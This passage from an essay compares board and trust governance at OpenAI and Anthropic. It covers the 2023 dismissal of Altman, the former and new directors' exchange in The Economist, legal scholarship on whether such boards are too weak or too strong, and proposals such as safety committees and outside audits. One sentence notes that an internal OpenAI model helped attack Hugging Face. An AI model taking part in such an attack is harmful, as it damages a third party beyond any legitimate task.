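Zilis's situation was the closest to Karnofsky's. Both had a close family connection to someone who was starting a competitor, and both knew confidential information about OpenAI. Zilis's case is better documented because Altman testified about why he had kept her on the board, while no one has given comparable testimony about why Karnofsky stayed through most of 2021.

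Hoffman's conflict came from his own role in creating a competitor, rather than from a relative's. If Semafor's sources were right that Altman insisted that he leave, OpenAI was stricter with Hoffman in 2023 than it apparently had been with Karnofsky two years earlier. By then AI companies were also competing much more openly for customers.

D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, an app that offers chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and competes with ChatGPT for users. This gave him a financial interest in OpenAI's prices and products. No published evidence shows that Quora's interests affected his decisions on Altman's dismissal or return.

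Altman and Brockman's abstention on the Helion agreement is the only publicly recorded recusal in these cases. It concerned one contract with an identifiable supplier, so they could easily tell when to withdraw. Christiano has since announced a much broader recusal in his government work. Karnofsky would have needed an equally broad recusal to remain on OpenAI's board in 2021, and withdrawing from every decision that could affect a competitor would have left him little to oversee.

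## What do the two cases show about designing boards with safety-minded directors?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they lacked the information, preparation and staff support to make the dismissal last. Anthropic's trustees have never publicly used their powers against the company's leaders, so it is unclear how well those powers would work. The two cases still suggest that directors need ways to check what executives tell them and a successor ready before they dismiss anyone. A committee that can delay releases has met much less resistance than the board that dismissed a chief executive. It is less clear whether directors can restrain an AI company from the inside at all.

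### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (The Economist, May 2024) that they had joined OpenAI hoping its self-governance could be a model for others. Their experience convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

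The former board members stood by Altman's dismissal, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They cited his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as signs that things had since got worse. Jan Leike, one of the safety leaders who quit that month, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Time reported.

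Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist four days later. They rejected the former directors' account, citing the WilmerHale review they had overseen, which found that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal. They also said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming", as reported in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They agreed with Toner and McCauley, however, that AI needs effective regulation.

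Much of the reply missed the former directors' main point. Toner had said since 2023 that the board acted over trust rather than safety, so the WilmerHale finding did not contradict her. Altman also had good reason to be open with the new directors, whatever he had done before. But Toner and McCauley were generalising from one company and one crisis, in which they had lost their seats. A better-prepared board might have resisted the same pressure.

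In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, questioned whether Taylor and Summers had written in good faith. He argued that the old directors had shown good faith by stepping down and restoring Altman rather than letting the company collapse. Their choice suggests that they wanted OpenAI to survive, despite Toner's remark that its destruction could be consistent with the mission, but they had few alternatives left when they made it.

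### Too weak or too powerful?

Legal scholars have drawn almost opposite lessons from the crisis. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that boards like OpenAI's are too weak. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how a company gradually gives up its social aims under market pressure. In their model, each shareholder owns too little of the company to feel responsible for its fate, so shareholders will sell to a bidder who promises higher profits. Managers abandon the social aims themselves to prevent such a takeover.

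*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders but overlooked a greater danger from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company cannot do without. Unhappy engineers can leave and take most of the company's value with them, which an unhappy shareholder cannot do by selling.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that such boards may do too little but warn that they may also do too much. They found only three companies that take investors' money but let self-appointed people override the investors for the sake of a conflicting mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Foundations or trusts also control the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, but their missions seldom conflict with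 profit.

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it a separate board, whose independent directors chose their own successors and protected the brand's social mission. For about two decades, they and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

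Several American states sold Unilever securities in response, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and defeated their own purpose. They think OpenAI's directors did the same in 2023.

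The comparison with OpenAI is only partly convincing. Its investors faced real financial risk for five days, but those who kept their stakes did very well. OpenAI was worth about $86 billion before the dismissal and, judging by the value of the foundation's stake, about $500 billion in October 2025.

It is also unclear whether the dismissal made OpenAI less safe. Fried and Reiter point out that Murati and Sutskever, whom they count among OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers, later left to start competitors. But Murati had wanted Altman to stay, and OpenAI has since gained a committee that can halt releases. Altman kept his job while most of the directors who removed him lost their seats, which is the clearest way the dismissal backfired.

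Fried and Reiter recommend a "kill switch", their name for the supermajority vote that let Anthropic's stockholders overrule the Trust. They acknowledge that it makes trustees more likely to do too little. Their argument has also applied less well since Anthropic's listing, because the founders and employees, rather than outside investors, now appear to hold the power to overrule the Trust.

Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He and Reiter also thank Summers for comments, as well as John Morley, who helped design Anthropic's Trust. They are not complete outsiders, though none of this undermines their reading of the legal documents.

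The two diagnoses are compatible because OpenAI's board could start a crisis that endangered the company but could not get the outcome it wanted.

### Acting directly or choosing who acts

| | Directors who act directly (OpenAI, November 2023) | Trustees who choose directors (Anthropic, November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Four directors could dismiss the chief executive in a single vote | Trustees must persuade four directors, or replace up to three and find a fourth vote |
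| Information | Executives' reports and a right to inspect the charity's records | A right to request information from the company, with exceptions; no trustee is a director |
| Exposure to pressure | Staff, executives and Microsoft pressed the directors themselves | Founders can refuse consent for a fourth director; staff and customers would probably press the directors before the trustees |
| Ease of reversal | Legally, only the directors could reverse their decision; in practice they did so within five days | Directors can reverse their own decisions; founders and employees together appear able to overrule the Trust |

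Acting quickly helped OpenAI's directors only on the first day, because they then had to persuade hundreds of people who had heard nothing beforehand. Anthropic's trustees would have to start persuading people much earlier, since they need directors to act for them.

Trustees also have less information than directors do. A director hears executives answer questions and can notice an evasive reply, while a trustee may have to rely on someone else's account of the meeting. But trustees are less likely to become loyal to the executives they oversee.

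*Amoral Drift* cites research suggesting that companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, keep to their missions better when the foundation's directors stay separate from the company's managers. Anthropic's design separates the two more than OpenAI's, where nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. But other studies found that such companies do best when the foundation's directors feel like owners. *Amoral Drift* doubts that Anthropic's trustees will feel this way, given their one-year terms and early departures.

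The separation also depends on whom the trustees choose. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, but not Chris Liddell, among the Trust's four appointees in April 2026. They cite no source for this, but they reviewed Anthropic's certificates of incorporation and spoke to people familiar with its history. Anthropic never said who had elected Liddell. If Fried and Reiter are right, the Trust's appointees were a majority only because they included Amodei, a founder and the company's president.

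### Better-informed and better-prepared directors

Giving directors their own staff is probably the cheapest improvement. An investigator working for OpenAI's board could have checked the second-hand claims in Sutskever's memo before the vote. Taylor and Summers's almost daily contact with the company can't fully replace such staff, because much of what directors learn that way comes from the people they supervise.

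Such staff would still need access to the company's systems, and employees might write less down if they thought the board would read it. In November 2023, involving more people would also have made a leak more likely. A permanent staff would reduce that risk, because nobody would take its routine questions as a sign that the board was about to dismiss someone.

Both companies left seats empty for long periods. A deadline can help fill them. The attorneys general set one for the OpenAI Foundation, which met it by appointing Christiano.

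But a deadline doesn't settle a disagreement about whom to appoint. OpenAI's deadlocked directors would also have needed a way to break a tie, such as letting someone outside the board choose between the final candidates. And a hurried choice can be worse than an empty seat, especially if it gives one faction lasting control.

The case for preparing a successor and a public explanation is stronger. OpenAI's directors had neither a successor who supported them nor a detailed explanation, and staff told them in a letter that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as Fan and Nguyen (2025) report in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Any board can keep an up-to-date list of possible successors without alarming its chief executive, because doing so is a normal part of a board's work.

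A public explanation is harder to prepare because it takes lawyers and witnesses, some of whom may warn the person under investigation. OpenAI's directors could have removed that risk by putting the accusations to Altman themselves and investigating his answers, though they would have lost the advantage of surprise. Altman might then have rallied the staff before the vote instead of after it, but the directors would have known how much support he had before they voted.

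Recruiting from several networks would make a board's decisions easier to defend. Because Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, critics could blame the movement for a decision that also needed Sutskever's and D'Angelo's votes. Fan and Nguyen warn more generally that close connections among investors and founders, along with the influence of effective altruism, make conflicts at AI companies worse.

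Choosing members from varied backgrounds has a drawback if it leaves nobody who specialises in AI safety, as happened on OpenAI's board after the crisis and on Anthropic's Trust after Christiano left. Business circles are networks too, so replacing directors from effective altruism with executives whose companies buy from OpenAI changes the likely bias but does not remove it.

### Staff shares and computing power

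None of these measures would have changed the staff's financial interest in Altman's return. *Amoral Drift* notes that OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two employee share sales, nearly tripling the value of the staff's equity. The paper suggests awarding employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over several years, and fewer if it has accidents.

They also point out why this might not work. Someone has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted from its mission could set easy targets. An independent body like Anthropic's Trust would be a more credible judge. A three-year award does little to discourage work whose dangers might appear only after ten years. A researcher who dislikes the conditions can take a job at a competitor that offers ordinary shares.

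Paying people in cash would avoid the problem, but start-ups seldom have enough. *Amoral Drift* considers two kinds of debt that could raise it. With the first, the company doesn't have to repay the loan if it meets its social goals. With the second, lenders accept low interest, but their loans turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake. Both need lenders who will sacrifice some profit for safety, and *Amoral Drift* suggests there are probably too few of them to finance a leading AI company.

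Dependence on one supplier may be easier to reduce. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. A company with several suppliers can survive losing one. But Microsoft's most effective move in November 2023 was its offer to hire OpenAI's staff, which any rich competitor could have made. More suppliers would have protected OpenAI's computing power, but they would not have made its employees less likely to leave.

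### Power over releases

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the most promising change since the crisis because it can delay a release, which harms employees and investors much less than losing their chief executive would.

Fan and Nguyen propose that American states require something similar by law. Every AI start-up would need a board committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. Their model is the audit committee that oversees a public company's accounts. The safety committee would arrange regular audits and recommend safety rules to the full board.

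The committee Fan and Nguyen propose would have more expertise than OpenAI's but apparently less power, because they do not mention a right to halt a release. Finding enough experts is also difficult. Fan and Nguyen suggest that candidates could join a list kept by the venture capital industry's trade association. But many independent specialists have had funding from Open Philanthropy, and many others work for AI companies, so a legal requirement to appoint experts could make boards more dependent on the networks critics already worry about.

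Companies can also choose where to incorporate, so a requirement in only one or two states might lead them to go elsewhere. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up that status after about a year, according to Gadinis (2026).

Fried and Reiter are more worried that OpenAI's committee has too much power. Under OpenAI's charter, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters, which many AI projects involve. In theory, a determined committee could stop much of the company's business. Fried and Reiter think this is unlikely for now, partly because engineers could take an abandoned project to a competitor, but they expect the risk to grow as new directors replace the current ones.

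There is no sign yet that the committee intervenes too much. The delays its chairman has described caused no known conflict, and its power over releases did not cover the internal model that helped attack Hugging Face. Nobody knows how staff and investors would react if the committee held back the company's most important product for a year.

### Enforcement from outside

Public benefit corporations do not solve the problem by themselves, but they give directors more discretion. Stavros Gadinis illustrated this with the sale of Twitter, Boston 25 News reported. In his example, Twitter's directors distrust Elon Musk but have to accept his offer because it is so far above the company's value. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other interests and refuse.

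The law permits directors to refuse but rarely requires them to. Anthropic's general counsel told Time that the structure provides "a flexibility, not a mandate". *Amoral Drift* adds that courts rarely second-guess careful decisions by directors without conflicts of interest, so even an ordinary company's board has a lot of room to consider the public.

The Trust's rules have a similar gap. Anthropic's stockholders can enforce them in court, but *Amoral Drift* argues that stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company and would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it take profitable risks.

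Public officials can close some of these gaps. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control of the company, which had planned to end that control. This is the best evidence in either case for outside enforcement, because the officials did not depend on OpenAI for their jobs and its staff could not pressure them by threatening to quit. Still, Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the determination, resources or political influence to keep supervising OpenAI closely.

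Toner has proposed more specialised checks. In a TED talk, she called for outside auditors so that AI companies "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop. She also wanted companies to report incidents, as airlines do after a crash. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to report serious incidents, but a report is useful only if someone has the expertise and authority to act on it.

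Competition is another reason for industry-wide rules. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two companies have boards willing to abandon a dangerous but profitable project, other companies will pursue it. Even a perfect board at OpenAI could therefore do only part of what its mission requires.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas raised a different objection to OpenAI's structure in IAI's *We need to democratize AI*. They found it alarming that four people who had barely explained themselves could make such a decision. They also thought state regulation was too slow, and argued for more democratic corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests. A board chosen more democratically might have won more public sympathy in November 2023, but the staff and Microsoft could have put it under the same pressure.

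### Did the people, the structure or the whole idea fail?

Some observers blamed the directors. Soon after the crisis, a commentary from the business school IMD described "desperate amateurishness" in the dismissal and its reversal, and Sutskever himself later blamed the board's inexperience. The staff's letter partly supports this view. According to Fan and Nguyen, the signatories asked for two new lead independent directors and named Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, so they were not rejecting board oversight altogether.

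But more experienced directors would have had the same poor information and depended just as much on staff and Microsoft. They might also have been less willing to confront a successful chief executive. Ben & Jerry's shows how hard it is to separate the effects of people from those of structure. Its arrangement with Unilever seemed to work for two decades, then broke down under a later chair whose priorities Unilever had not foreseen. If directors can choose their successors without limit, the structure has to work with whomever they choose.

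Toner and McCauley's broader claim that companies cannot reliably restrain themselves is the hardest to test. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that an AI company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it is unclear whether the board had any part in it. The claim also allows for some good decisions, since it is only that self-governance is unreliable. Stronger evidence against it would be a board that imposed a long, expensive delay over its executives' objections without losing the company's staff, but neither company has provided such a case.

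The evidence from 2023 best fits a combination of causes. The directors made avoidable mistakes, and the structure gave them formal control without reliable information. Financial pressure then made those mistakes very hard to correct. Better directors or a better structure might have improved the board's chances, but one crisis is too little evidence to tell by how much.

The two cases are also not independent, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and designed their structure with its example in mind. The companies differ in their leaders, investors and legal form as well as in how their boards work, and any of these differences could explain why only one has had a public crisis. Fried and Reiter suggest several possible reasons why Anthropic has avoided one, including its youth and its kill switch, but say they do not know which is right. Gadinis calls both structures "untested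 machinery".

Ben & Jerry's adds only a little evidence. Fried and Reiter stress that the two companies whose investors could not remove such directors, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, both had public breakdowns. But if each arrangement had an even chance of breaking down, both would do so a quarter of the time. It is also uncertain whether Ben & Jerry's belongs in this group, because its new owner introduced term limits in 2025 that forced out the chair and two other directors. The three are challenging this in court, and if they lose, an owner could remove such directors after all.
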